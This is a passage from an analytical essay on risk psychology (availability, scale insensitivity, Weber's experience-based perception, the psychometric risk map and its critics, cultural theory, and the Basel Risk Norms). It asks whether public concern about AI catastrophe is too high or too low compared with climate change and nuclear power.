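The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends the reasoning behind this benchmark with a rule from safety engineering that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He thinks even well-qualified commentators on AI overlook this rule. Taken literally, though, it is very demanding. If we are willing to ignore a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills ten people, which is 0.01 expected deaths, then by the same standard we could ignore an event that kills everyone only if its chance were below about 1 in 800 billion.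 We can imagine many disasters that nobody can rule out with that much confidence. So the rule is a good reason to examine a danger, but it doesn't settle how much to worry about it.

In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) offers a more general explanation for why people neglect some risks. In the "tragedy of the commons", people deplete a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each of them gains by taking more. Societies can learn from experience to solve that problem, but they have little or no experience of rare catastrophes, so Wiener expects the public to be less concerned about them than experts are. In the early surveys on nuclear power, the public was more concerned than experts.

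### Availability

One source of neglect is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. More English words have R as their third letter than begin with R, but most people think the opposite because words like "rope" are easier to recall than words like "park". Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, describes how the same habit distorts estimates of risk. People in one study thought that accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. In a follow-up, such errors correlated at .85 and .89 with how selectively two newspapers reported deaths.

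Floods are a closer parallel to AI, because the danger lies outside people's experience. Many people refuse flood insurance even when the government subsidises it heavily. Research from the 1960s suggested that people living on flood plains treated the worst recent flood as the worst that could happen. Dams can make this worse. They stop small floods, so people feel safe and take fewer precautions, and a rare large flood then does so much damage that average yearly damage rises.

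Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, concludes that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because it has never happened. The closest humanity has come may be the Toba supereruption around 73,000 BCE, which may have left only a few thousand people alive, but that was long before written history.

Institutions can make the same mistake. *High impact low probability events* (McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 109 papers on rare disasters and found that governments often give these disasters low priority because spending on frequent hazards is easier to justify. When officials reduce each hazard to a single score that combines impact and probability, a rare catastrophe can score the same as a frequent minor hazard. The review's findings about the public are less clear, since individuals may either overestimate rare disasters or dismiss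 them entirely.

### Insensitivity to scale

Even people who do think about a catastrophe may not take in its size. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would accept to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The groups were told different numbers of birds, and their average answers were:

| Birds saved each year | Average payment |
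| --- | --- |
| 2,000 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $78 |
| 200,000 | $88 |

The usual explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird covered in oil and pay according to how that image makes them feel. A rival explanation is that people have a rough sum in mind for "the environment" and give that figure whatever they are asked. In that case, we can learn little from their answers about how they value birds.

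People respond similarly to risks to human life. When researchers raised the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water about 600-fold, the amount people would pay to avoid it rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23, or roughly $4 more for each tenfold increase in risk. Yudkowsky thinks our emotional response to disasters follows the same pattern, so that raising the death toll from 10 million to 100 million hardly strengthens our determination to prevent the disaster.

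Sunstein's probability neglect could make people worry too much or too little about AI, depending on the true odds. Insensitivity to scale more clearly leads to too little concern. Both sides agree that an extinction would be enormous, so people who respond to it much as they respond to a smaller disaster give its size too little weight. However, the bird experiment has the same weakness as the electric shock experiment, because each person saw only one number. People might respond more strongly to scale if they saw the sizes side by side.

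### Whether people think extinction is uniquely bad

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to compare catastrophes of different sizes. They surveyed about 2,500 members of the British and American public and students at Oxford. Their main question came from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those who did whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two.

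If only the number of deaths matters, the gap between no catastrophe and one that kills 80% of people is four times as large as the gap between 80% and 100%. With 8 billion people alive, the first gap is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion. Parfit thought the second gap was greater, because survivors could rebuild and extinction would also take away everyone who might have lived later. Schubert and colleagues call this judging extinction "uniquely bad". The table gives the share of people who did so, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

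| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a long and far better future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

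The increases over the basic version were clear except for the American sterilisation result, which was not quite statistically significant. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the suffering of the immediate victims and forget about the long term unless someone reminds them. They also put the question to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86% judged extinction uniquely bad even in the basic version.

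These results support the claim that people overlook part of what is at stake, but whether that is an error is debatable. Someone who thinks morality concerns only people who exist, or will exist anyway, can defend the majority's answer. Schubert and colleagues suggest that more reflection might change people's minds, since participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to judge extinction uniquely bad. That is weak evidence, and the prompt that most increased that judgment described a world without war, crime or sadness, which comes close to suggesting the answer. The case for worrying more about AI doesn't depend on this dispute, because the 800 million expected deaths above include only people alive today.

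A smaller study in the same paper complicates the argument. Its 183 American participants felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent extinction, with an average answer of 6.0 on a seven-point scale. On average they also thought that funding work against extinction was more important than funding areas such as education and health care (5.4, where 4 is neutral). Taken literally, these answers suggest a very worried public. But the study didn't measure what people would give up to prevent extinction, and step 3 predicts exactly this combination of stated worry and little action. Two older surveys that Schubert and colleagues summarise provide some evidence that people see extinction as remote. A slight majority of respondents did not expect humanity to go extinct, and most of those who did thought it was at least 500 years away. None of these studies included questions about AI specifically.

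### Why global warming did not frighten people

In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), the psychologist Elke Weber asked why citizens and governments were so much less concerned about global warming than climate scientists were. She argued that worry, more than calculation, moves people to protect themselves. People may worry because something bad has happened to them or because they have read or heard about a danger, but reading or hearing about it usually has a weaker effect.

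Her evidence for the difference came from two card experiments. Both used one deck that always paid the same amount and another that was a gamble with the same average payoff. In one experiment, people drew from the decks as often as they liked until they knew which they preferred, and then drew one card for real money. In the other, people saw charts showing exactly what each deck contained.

| Certain payment | Gamble | Chose the certain payment after drawing cards | Chose it after seeing charts |
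| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $9 | 90% chance of $10 | 24% | 72% |
| $1 | 10% chance of $10 | 68% | 40% |
| $3 | 50% chance of $6 | 39% | 25% |
| $1 | 50% chance of $2 | 58% | 24% |
| $6 | 50% chance of $12 | 42% | 45% |

In the top row the rare outcome is getting nothing. People who had drawn cards mostly ignored that possibility and gambled, while people who had seen the chart mostly avoided the gamble. Weber's explanation is that people who learn by experience keep updating an impression that gives more weight to recent outcomes. Suppose someone's impression of the gambling deck moves a fifth of the way towards each new card. After a long run of $10 cards, the deck seems to be worth $10. A blank card lowers that to $8, below the certain $9, and it takes four more $10 cards to bring it back above $9. Since only one card in ten is blank, the deck usually looks better than it is, but it looks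 much worse just after a blank.

Rarity cannot explain every difference in the table. A 50% chance of $2 has no rare outcome, yet the two groups still differed by 34 percentage points. The top row is the best evidence for Weber's account because its gap is larger and runs in the opposite direction.

On this account, people will worry too little about global warming on average and too much straight after a disaster. In 2006 few Americans had suffered serious harm that they could connect to warming. Even farmers, whose income depends on the weather, might not have noticed enough to be alarmed. Climate scientists who worked in the Arctic or on Pacific islands had seen the effects, and their training also made them more willing to trust models. People also imagine tomorrow's hurricane concretely, but they think of coastal flooding in 30 or 50 years abstractly, which provokes less feeling. Cutting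 emissions means accepting a definite loss now to avoid a harm that people imagine only vaguely.

Applying this to AI is complicated because nobody has experienced a catastrophe from advanced AI, so people know about it only from descriptions. In the card experiments, people who relied on descriptions gave the rare bad outcome more weight than people who learned from experience. Taken alone, that would predict too much concern about AI. Weber's example of childhood vaccination fits this pattern. Some parents refuse the vaccine after reading that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure, while doctors, who are the better judges here, remember thousands of uneventful injections and recommend it.

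Weber knew that people who read a description of a small risk may give it too much weight or ignore it completely, as they do when they turn down flood insurance. She suggested, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the hazard's position on the risk map might determine which they do. Presumably people would overweight small risks they dread and dismiss the others. If she is right, whether people react to AI as they did to climate change or to nuclear power depends a good deal on how much they dread it.

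### Where climate change falls on the risk map

Weber inferred where climate change would fall on Slovic's 1987 map from how people probably think about it, rather than from ratings. She argued that people who think of warming as a gradual change in temperature and rainfall will regard it as familiar and, in principle, controllable, because they can always move from Miami to Vancouver. That would give it low scores on both dread and unknown risk. She thought only sudden, catastrophic change and the harm to future generations could provoke a gut reaction.

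Ratings of environmental dangers exist, but they are hard to place on Slovic's map. McDaniels, Axelrod and Slovic (1995), in *Characterizing perception of ecological risk*, asked 68 university students to rate 65 items on 30 characteristics and on general risk to the natural environment, and found five factors in the ratings: impact on species, human benefits, impact on humans, avoidability and knowledge of impacts. Knowledge resembles the unknown-risk axis and avoidability resembles control, but there is no separate dread factor. The questions were also about risk to nature, whereas those in the 1978 questionnaire were about the chance that people would die.

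*Perceived ecological risks of global change*, a related article that apparently uses the same ratings, compares climate change, ozone depletion and species loss. The students judged the sources of these changes quite differently from the consequences. For example, they did not see refrigeration the way they saw the ozone loss that refrigerants caused. People may be alarmed by a disaster and still feel comfortable with the ordinary activities that lead to it, which is a different kind of under-concern from the one Weber describes.

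### How far the precedent applies to AI

One difference between AI and climate change is that people already have vivid pictures of an AI catastrophe. In the *Terminator* films a military computer system called Skynet turns on humanity and starts a nuclear war. Such films should make the danger easy to imagine and so, through the availability heuristic, raise concern. Yudkowsky complains that journalists cite *Terminator* as though it were a historical case, a mistake he calls generalising from fictional evidence.

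His chapter offers a possible answer. People often find a detailed story more probable than a general one, although each added detail makes it less so. In one study, business students would pay more for terrorism insurance on the flight home from Thailand ($17.19) than for cover on the whole trip ($7.44). People might likewise worry about robot soldiers and give little thought to dangers that are harder to film. They may also remember the films and dismiss the subject as fiction. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither is a finding about AI. Climate change was also the subject of a film, *The Day After Tomorrow*, in 2004, and two years later Weber still thought the public showed little concern.

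People also feel AI's benefits directly, and pleasant daily use might make it seem safe. In an experiment that Yudkowsky reports, information that made people think a technology was riskier also made them think it was less beneficial, although the information had no logical bearing on the benefits. People seem to merge the two into one good or bad impression. Yudkowsky recalls that he once felt no anxiety about AI because he expected more benefit from it than from any other technology, and that he changed his mind after studying the problem in detail. But nuclear power also provided a daily benefit, electricity, and people dreaded it anyway.

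The climate precedent also doesn't fit the argument fully, because concern did rise. Carlton and Jacobson (2013) cite a 2010 survey in which almost half of Americans were "not very" or "not at all" worried about climate change. By the early 2020s, roughly two in three were at least somewhat worried, according to surveys by Yale and George Mason universities. Part of the increase was a recovery from a sharp fall after the 2008 financial crisis, but the share who were very worried had grown well beyond its earlier level.

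Weber had predicted something like this. She called the problem "ultimately self-corrective" because personal evidence of warming would eventually make people worry, though perhaps too late. Dialogue Earth's *The psychology of climate change* describes a Michigan survey that fits her prediction. Just over a quarter of residents said they had experienced global warming, most often through changes in the seasons, and their reports matched the climate record. But people who already believe in warming may be more likely to notice such changes, so the survey can't show that the experience came before the belief.

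Whether people would learn about AI's dangers in the same way depends on how a catastrophe would happen. If serious but limited accidents came first, people might react to them faster than they did to warming, because an AI accident is a single event that can make headlines, as Three Mile Island did. If the first serious accident were an unrecoverable catastrophe, people would have no chance to learn from it. That possibility is the strongest reason to treat AI differently from an ordinary hazard, but it rests on a view about how AI will develop, which the psychology of climate change cannot provide.

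### Whether worry about AI takes attention from climate change

In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (2025), the philosophers Nicholas Agar and Murilo Vilaça use the comparison with climate change to suggest that AI may be feared too much. They accept that a hostile superintelligence is possible, but think it has a charisma that climate change lacks, much as the Siberian tiger attracts more conservation money and sympathy than an endangered mole-rat. They distinguish reasons for worry that come with new evidence about a threat from influences that don't, such as a well-made film. The television series *The Last of Us* made people ask whether a fungus could wipe out humanity, although no fungus of the genus it features infects any mammal. Agar and Vilaça allow that ChatGPT's abilities are a real reason to worry somewhat more about AI, but suspect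 that Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, accounts for much of the rest of the worry.

They then borrow Weber's idea of a "finite pool of worry", that people who worry more about one thing worry less about others. If that is right, fear of Skynet uses up concern that climate change deserves, which is also Pinker's complaint about exotic threats. Weber's main evidence comes from Argentine farmers who made decisions about an imaginary growing season. After receiving a forecast of bad weather, they worried more about the climate and less about politics, although nothing political had changed. Farmers who worried more about politics also tended to worry less about climate, with correlations of about −.5. This is suggestive, but it comes from one group in a hypothetical exercise, and both dangers threatened the farmers' income. Someone who fears AI may simply worry about large dangers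 in general.

Agar and Vilaça also say that they do not estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is. Without an estimate, they can show that some of the worry has a bad cause but not that there is too much of it, because films could push people's concern upwards from a level that was much too low. Their argument has the same gap as step 4 of the argument they oppose.

Another reply concerns the expert estimates used as the benchmark. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, a post on the same forum as the one about Ord, argues that people tend to worry more about existential risks that are harder to analyse. Researchers know a great deal about climate change, and much of what they know makes extinction look unlikely. AI remains near the top of the list of worries partly because nobody can analyse it as thoroughly. The post estimates a roughly 90% chance that understanding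 such a risk better would make us less worried.

This does not mean that current estimates are too high. Suppose a person puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10, and research could eventually show either that it is certain or that there is no danger. By that estimate, the research has a 9 in 10 chance of ruling out the danger and a 1 in 10 chance of confirming it. The average of those results is still 1 in 10, so the person has no reason to lower the estimate in advance. The reply does explain why AI and climate change can sit so far apart in experts' rankings even if the dangers themselves differ less.

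## The view that a place on the risk map cannot show whether concern is right

People who think the public fears AI too much and people who think it fears AI too little both assume that a hazard's place on the risk map helps show whether the public has misjudged it. Some risk researchers disagree. Slovic argues that dread can express what people value, so it need not be a mistake about probability. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objects that the map explains too little of any one person's concern to support conclusions about that concern.

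### What lay people count besides deaths

According to Margolis's *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*, the prevailing explanation of the gap between expert and lay ratings is that ordinary people have a richer idea of risk. Besides deaths, they care whether anyone agreed to the risk, whether the authorities managing it have earned their trust, and what it might do to future generations. Margolis rejects this explanation, but it is coherent.

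Suppose 1,000 people take up a dangerous sport, and on average one of them dies each year, always in a separate accident. Another 1,000 people live below a dam that a power company built without asking them. If the dam collapses, it will kill them all.

| | Sport | Dam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People exposed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Did they agree to the risk? | yes | no |
| Deaths per accident | 1 | 1,000 |
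| Accidents per year, on average | 1 | 0.001 |
| Expected deaths per year | 1 | 1 |
| Each person's chance of dying in a year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

An analyst who equates risk with expected deaths must rate the two as equal. Someone can accept every number in the table, make no error about probability, and still think the dam is worse. They may believe that a company has no right to impose a danger on people who never accepted it, or that losing a whole community at once is worse than losing the same number of people one by one. Suppose they count a death without consent as twice as bad, and count an accident that kills N people as N^1.2 deaths. A collapse then counts as about 8,000 deaths instead of 1,000, and the dam scores 8 a year against 1 for the sport.

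Acting on these values can lead to more deaths, though. Suppose the same money could either halve the chance of a collapse, which would prevent 0.5 expected deaths a year, or buy safety equipment that would prevent 0.8 among the athletes. Choosing the dam would then mean 0.3 more expected deaths a year. And if the dam had only a one in a billion chance of collapsing each year, someone who still ranked it above the sport would have to count each death there as more than a million times as bad as a death in the sport. So whether strong dread of a hazard is reasonable still depends on how likely the disaster is, which the map's scales do not measure. For advanced AI, that likelihood is most of what people disagree about.

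There is good evidence that lay people have something other than deaths in mind when they judge risk. For *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks* (1996), Marris, Langford and O'Riordan interviewed 131 residents of Norwich, England, about 13 hazards. The residents rated each hazard from 1 to 5 on how risky it was, how many people it killed, how many it injured, how much it harmed things other than people, and how unacceptable its risk was. Nuclear power, ozone depletion and genetic engineering averaged 3.7 or more for riskiness but 2.7 or less for deaths and for injuries. Across the 13 hazards, riskiness correlated .69 with unacceptability and .63 with harm to things other than people, but only .33 with deaths.

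The evidence that people are weighing consent or fairness in particular is much weaker. Among the 95 lay raters whom Slovic and colleagues studied, perceived risk was almost unrelated to voluntariness. In Norwich, hazards that seemed more unfair on average also seemed less acceptable on average (a correlation of .78). But when Marris and colleagues compared individuals judging the same hazard, the two ratings were correlated for only four of the 13 hazards. This result is hard to interpret because many respondents struggled to understand the fairness question. Still, if people rejected a hazard because it seemed unfair, those who found it most unfair should usually have found it least acceptable.

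Slovic's argument also applies to experts. Science News' *Risky Business* reports his point that every way of counting deaths contains a value judgement. Suppose one hazard kills ten people aged 20 who would each have lived another 60 years, and another kills thirty people aged 75 who would each have lived another 10. The second is three times as bad by number of deaths, but the first is twice as bad by years of life lost (600 against 300). In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, Slovic concludes that "defining risk is thus an exercise in power", because whoever picks the measure largely decides which danger comes first. He adds that values also influence scientists' views, particularly when they work at the limits of their expertise. That fairly describes anyone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe. But once people agree to count deaths, a claim about how many there will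 be is right or wrong, whatever their values.

### Sjöberg's criticism and the problem with averages

In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), Sjöberg calls the psychometric model probably the leading explanation of perceived risk, but says it explains only around 20% of the variance in raw data, or how much unaveraged ratings differ from one another. If you used such a model to guess people's ratings, your typical error would be only about a tenth smaller than if you guessed the average every time. Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* puts the share even lower, at perhaps 15%, for how much risk people tolerate or how much they want it reduced.

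Studies that average the ratings first get far higher figures, such as the 60% in the 2013 replication. An invented example shows how averaging can produce such a gap. Four people rate three hazards for dread and risk, and each cell gives the dread rating, then the risk rating.

| Rater | Ladder | Dam | Reactor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Ben | 2, 4 | 3, 5 | 4, 6 |
| Cara | 4, 2 | 5, 3 | 6, 4 |
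| Dan | 4, 4 | 5, 5 | 6, 6 |
| Average | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |

In the bottom row, dread predicts risk perfectly, so it explains 100% of the variance. Across the twelve separate pairs of ratings, the correlation is .4 and dread explains 16%. Within any one column, it explains none. Ben and Dan think the reactor is riskier than Ann and Cara do, but Ben dreads it as little as Ann does, and Dan dreads it as much as Cara does. Averaging cancels out these personal differences and leaves only the differences between hazards.

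In Norwich, Marris and colleagues found that people rated hazards with more delayed effects as riskier on average, with a correlation of .74 across hazards. When they compared individuals' ratings of sunbathing, the correlation was .30. An average can also match almost nobody's view. Accidents in the home scored exactly 3.0 for involuntariness, the middle of the scale, because 41 people thought the risk was voluntary and 38 thought it was not. Marris and colleagues call it a fallacy to draw conclusions about individuals from averages, and suspect that some early interpretations of the psychometric studies did this. If a survey finds that AI scores high on both dread and overall risk, the people who dread AI aren't necessarily the ones who think it riskiest.

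Their figures for the model's explanatory power are higher than Sjöberg's. Depending on the hazard and the definition of risk, the nine characteristics together explained between 14% and 50% of the differences between individuals, with war as the only exception. They also describe a German study of 408 people and 30 hazards, which found between 21% and 57% for risk to oneself. So 20% is towards the bottom of the range, and giving a single figure for the model's explanatory power is misleading.

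Sjöberg proposes an alternative model based on people's attitude to the hazard, their general sensitivity to risk and their specific fear of the hazard, and reports that it explains well over 30–40% of the variance in perceived risk. This is a real improvement, but part of it may come from measuring nearly the same thing twice. Someone who dislikes nuclear power will probably also call it risky, and a correlation cannot show whether the dislike or the perceived risk came first.

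### Characteristics the map leaves out or moves around

Factor analysis can only find dimensions that the questionnaire covers. One of Sjöberg's main complaints is that the standard list leaves out whether a technology is unnatural or tampers with nature. When he added an "unnatural risk" factor, the model improved considerably, and the Times Higher Education article attributes most opposition to nuclear waste sites to their seeming unnatural. This could matter a great deal for genetic engineering, because neither dread risk nor unknown risk fully captures an objection to tampering with nature. However, people aren't always alarmed by things they consider unnatural. Earlier research at the University of East Anglia, where Marris and colleagues worked, had found that many people regard food colourings and microwave ovens as unnatural, yet the Norwich residents gave both low scores on all five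 definitions of risk.

In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, Sjöberg argues that novelty carries little weight in perceived risk and that researchers have not measured dread properly. The 1978 questionnaire gives some support to his point about dread, because it asked whether people in general had learned to live with a risk or dreaded it, which is partly a question about other people's feelings. He also says that most experts perceive risks much as the public does, but judge a risk to be drastically smaller when they are responsible for managing it. If so, the gap between expert and lay ratings depends on which experts a researcher asks.

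The questions that researchers do ask can also shift from one factor to another. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Risk Research*, used three datasets on the American public's views of the COVID-19 pandemic, the mpox (formerly monkeypox) outbreak and the vaccines for each disease. It applied factor analysis to nine standard measures for each of these four topics. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences always belonged to the dread factor, and the two items about what the public and scientists don't know always belonged to the unknown factor. For two of the four topics, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor.

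Those two characteristics had already moved from the unknown factor to dread since 1978, and now sometimes belong to neither. This complicates any attempt to place AI on the map, because people often fear losing control of it. If people thought AI uncontrollable but only moderately deadly, it would score high on dread in a study that counts control towards dread and about average in one that doesn't, even though their opinion of AI was the same.

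The 2026 study is also limited because all four of its subjects are a disease or a vaccine. It analyses one hazard at a time, which shows how people differ, whereas Slovic's 1987 map shows how hazards differ. Control could be separate from dread in one kind of analysis and not in the other.

A hazard's place on the map can also change over time. Wong and Yang (2023), in *Risk Perception of the COVID-19 Vaccines*, note that vaccination rated low on both dread and unknown risk in the original work but higher on both by 2016. Their own survey of 1,025 Americans in August 2021 found the same trend for the COVID-19 vaccines. A new vaccine in a pandemic is not a fair comparison with vaccination in general, but the 2016 ratings predate the pandemic. Unless vaccines had become more dangerous, people's view of them changed without a matching change in harm.

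### Cultural theory's account of who fears what

The averages also hide disagreements that the psychometric studies did not originally set out to explain. In 1982, the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky offered an explanation that became known as the cultural theory of risk. They argued that people pay attention to the dangers that threaten their preferred way of organising society. The theory sorts ways of life by "group", how strongly people belong to bounded groups, and "grid", how far fixed roles and rules limit their choices.

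| Worldview | Group | Grid | What its holders fear, according to the theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchist | strong | strong | Threats to social order, such as crime; they are calm about technologies that experts approve |
| Egalitarian | strong | weak | Irreversible and unfair catastrophes, especially from powerful and secretive institutions |
| Individualist | weak | weak | Limits on their freedom to bargain with others, such as business regulation |
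| Fatalist | weak | strong | Nothing in particular, since they think that fate and chance decide what happens |

Marris and colleagues tested this on the same Norwich residents. Before the survey they made 25 predictions about which worldviews would go with concern about which hazards, and 18 held. People with more egalitarian views worried more about nuclear power and rated it more dreaded, more catastrophic and less voluntary. Hierarchists worried about mugging and terrorism. People rating the same hazard sometimes had different dangers in mind. Egalitarians thought of car driving as a source of pollution and road building, while individualists thought of crashes. Marris and colleagues had expected genetic engineering to trouble only egalitarians, but it also troubled hierarchists and fatalists. This may be because some respondents took the term to mean altering human beings.

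If the theory is right, nuclear power has no single place on the map, and AI probably doesn't either. An egalitarian might fear that a few companies will control AI, while an individualist might worry more about governments restricting it. Both could be right about the probability of an accident.

The theory predicts the direction of people's fears better than their strength. The highest correlation between any worldview and any rating of risk was .34, so a worldview explained at most about 11% of the differences between people. Of the 260 correlations, 77 were statistically significant when chance alone would have produced about 13, so the pattern is real but weak. The types are also hard to find in people, since only 14% of respondents scored above the midpoint on just one worldview, and the questionnaire could not clearly separate hierarchists from individualists. Sjöberg, who had already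 questioned the theory in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception* (1998), puts its share of the variance at no more than 5–10%, well below that of the psychometric model, which he also criticises.

### How defenders of the map reply

One reply is that policy needs averages. In 1987, Slovic described the research as meant to help policymakers anticipate how the public will respond to hazards. A government that wants to know whether a new technology will meet more resistance than an old one does not need to know why one person worries more than another, so Sjöberg's 20% does not matter for that use. But a government also needs to know when the public is divided, and an average of 3.0 can mean either that everyone is moderately concerned or that some people are very concerned and others hardly at all.

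Another reply is that critics have confused two changes. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, agree that averaging inflates the relationships, but point out that most studies that stopped averaging also switched from comparing hazards to comparing people. In the invented ratings above, each step up in dread along Ann's row comes with an equal step up in risk, and the same is true of Ben, Cara and Dan. So, without any averaging, dread perfectly explains why each of them thinks the reactor is riskier than the ladder, but it does not explain why they disagree about the reactor. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) reports that the usual factors explain more for individual participants than researchers had thought. However, its two factors were catastrophic potential and "social and personal exposure",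 so it supports the dread axis better than the unknown one.

Defenders can also point out that the dread factor reappeared in the 2013 replication, and that its three core items stayed together for all four subjects of the 2026 study. Sjöberg answers that replication with the same misleading method is "irrelevant to its validity". He is right that repeating the questions cannot show whether they were good ones. But the 2026 study analysed differences between people, so its dread factor can't be an artefact of averaging over them. A more serious doubt is that the items overlap in meaning, since a factor made of near-synonyms would replicate anywhere. In Norwich, average ratings of dread and of how likely people are to die correlated at .90.

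Slovic's defence of lay judgement and Sjöberg's criticism are hard to fully accept together. If the rated characteristics leave most of the differences between individuals unexplained, they are poor evidence that a particular person fears a technology out of concern for consent or fairness. A better test would ask people both how likely they think a disaster is and how much they want done about it. Someone who wants strict regulation despite putting the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 may place great weight on avoiding mass death, whereas someone who wants it because they put the chance at 1 in 2 is relying on a factual claim that could be wrong.

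## Where surveys place AI on dread, control, novelty and catastrophe

The argument that people fear AI too much starts from the claim that they see it as new, poorly understood, imposed on them and potentially catastrophic. Researchers can check this by asking people to rate AI and other hazards on the same scales. Several surveys have covered AI alongside other hazards, and they support some parts of the claim much better than others. Americans report about as much fear of some effects of AI as of climate change. There is far less evidence about control and novelty. Several of the surveys also include questions about nuclear war, which is a different hazard from nuclear power.

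### The Basel Risk Norms

*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) introduced the Basel Risk Norms, a modern equivalent of the 1978 questionnaire that uses nearly the same nine scales. The norms contain ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence and nuclear energy, while Slovic's 1987 map had 81.

The researchers built the list from 10,351 nouns and verbs by asking people which could count as a risk. Software could add up to three votes for words close in meaning to the hazards in earlier studies. A word needed either two human votes, or one human vote and at least two software votes. The researchers then dropped very rare words such as "barracuda" and near-duplicates such as "ashes" and "ash". Every item is therefore a single word or a two-word phrase. Someone rating "artificial intelligence" saw only those two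 words, which could refer to anything from a chess program to a superintelligence, and had to decide what they meant.

Two separate groups of people recruited online rated the items. One group of 1,506 people each rated 100 items from −100 to 100 on how risky or safe they were. The other group of 2,360 people each rated 20 items on all nine scales, from 1 to 7. Each item therefore received about 150 riskiness ratings and about 47 ratings on each of the nine scales. If the ratings of an item on one of these scales have a standard deviation of 1.7, the average of 47 ratings has a margin of error of about half a point. The averages are therefore precise enough to distinguish AI from a ladder, but probably not from nuclear energy if the two differ by a few tenths of a point.

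When the same person rates both dread and risk, a general dislike of the hazard can raise both answers, which is one reason to doubt the results of Sjöberg's rival model. The Basel data avoid this problem because separate groups gave the two ratings. Even so, the nine scales together explained 81.8% of the differences in average riskiness between items that the researchers had left out when fitting the model. Sjöberg's other objection still applies in full, because these are averages. We can learn almost nothing from the 81.8% about why one person finds AI riskier than another does.

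The article describes how the scales behave across all 1,004 risks but gives no separate scores for AI, nuclear energy or any other item, so it can't be used alone to tell whether people saw AI as closer to nuclear energy or to a kitchen appliance. The separate scores are in the study's open data. They are a baseline from an earlier period, because the researchers finished collecting ratings on 10 October 2022, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when far fewer people had used an AI system that could hold a conversation.

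### One main axis in place of two

The Basel data also raise doubts about the map's two dimensions, dread and unknown risk. Hussain and colleagues ran the usual principal component analysis on the nine scales. Two components accounted for almost 80% of the variation, much as in earlier studies, but most of that came from the first, and the second explained only marginally more than the third, fourth or fifth. The first component correlated .82 with riskiness and, like the usual dread factor, covered dread and fatality. But some of the scales that should have formed the unknown factor, including new–old and known–unknown, were related to the first component at least as strongly as to the second.

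The choice of hazards can produce this result even if nobody's view of any hazard changes. In the invented example used earlier to explain factor analysis, the ladder scored −1 on both axes, the reactor scored 1 on both, and the cable car and the food dye each scored 1 on one axis and −1 on the other. With one of each, the two axes are uncorrelated. If the list instead has eight ladders, eight reactors, two cable cars and two food dyes, 16 of the 20 items are high on both axes or low on both, and four are not, so the axes correlate at (16 − 4) ÷ 20 = .6. A single component then accounts for (1 + .6) ÷ 2 = 80% of the variation.

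A list of a thousand ordinary words probably contains many things that are plainly dangerous or plainly safe, and relatively few whose danger is unclear, like food dye. The 1987 list of chemicals and technologies had more of these unclear cases. The unknown axis therefore depends partly on what researchers choose to ask about. I would not call either list wrong, since there is no correct sample of hazards.

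This matters for AI because "high on dread and high on unknown risk" sounds like two separate findings. If the two go together across most hazards, the second adds little to the first. A strong link between newness and the main component also wouldn't show that people dread new hazards more than old ones, because the link could be positive or negative. People also dread very old hazards, such as murder and war.

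Hussain and colleagues also found that the words people associate with a thing help predict how risky it seems, beyond what the nine scales predict. They used embeddings, which represent a word's meaning as a list of numbers. Software usually learns these from which words occur together in text, but one set came from a project in which over 90,000 people named the words that a cue word brought to mind. The embeddings based on these free associations explained 74.9% of the differences in average riskiness on their own, and adding them to the nine scales raised the total from 81.8% to 91.0%. This fits the old suspicion that people dread nuclear power because it makes them think of nuclear weapons.

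Among other things, the scales did not capture how common and familiar a word is. Measures of familiarity had an average correlation of .26 with riskiness, and accounting for the nine scales lowered it by only .03. The newness scale measures whether a risk is new, not how often people come across the word. The phrase "artificial intelligence" has become much more common since 2022, which could have changed how risky AI seems without changing its rating on any of the nine scales. The study did not test this.

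### AI on lists of global risks

Other surveys list AI alongside other possible catastrophes and ask how likely or how bad each would be. In a 2018 survey published in 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans about 15 global risks taken from a World Economic Forum report. Each person was randomly assigned five of the risks, estimated the chance that each would happen within ten years, and rated its impact from 0 to 4, where 2 meant moderate and 3 meant severe.

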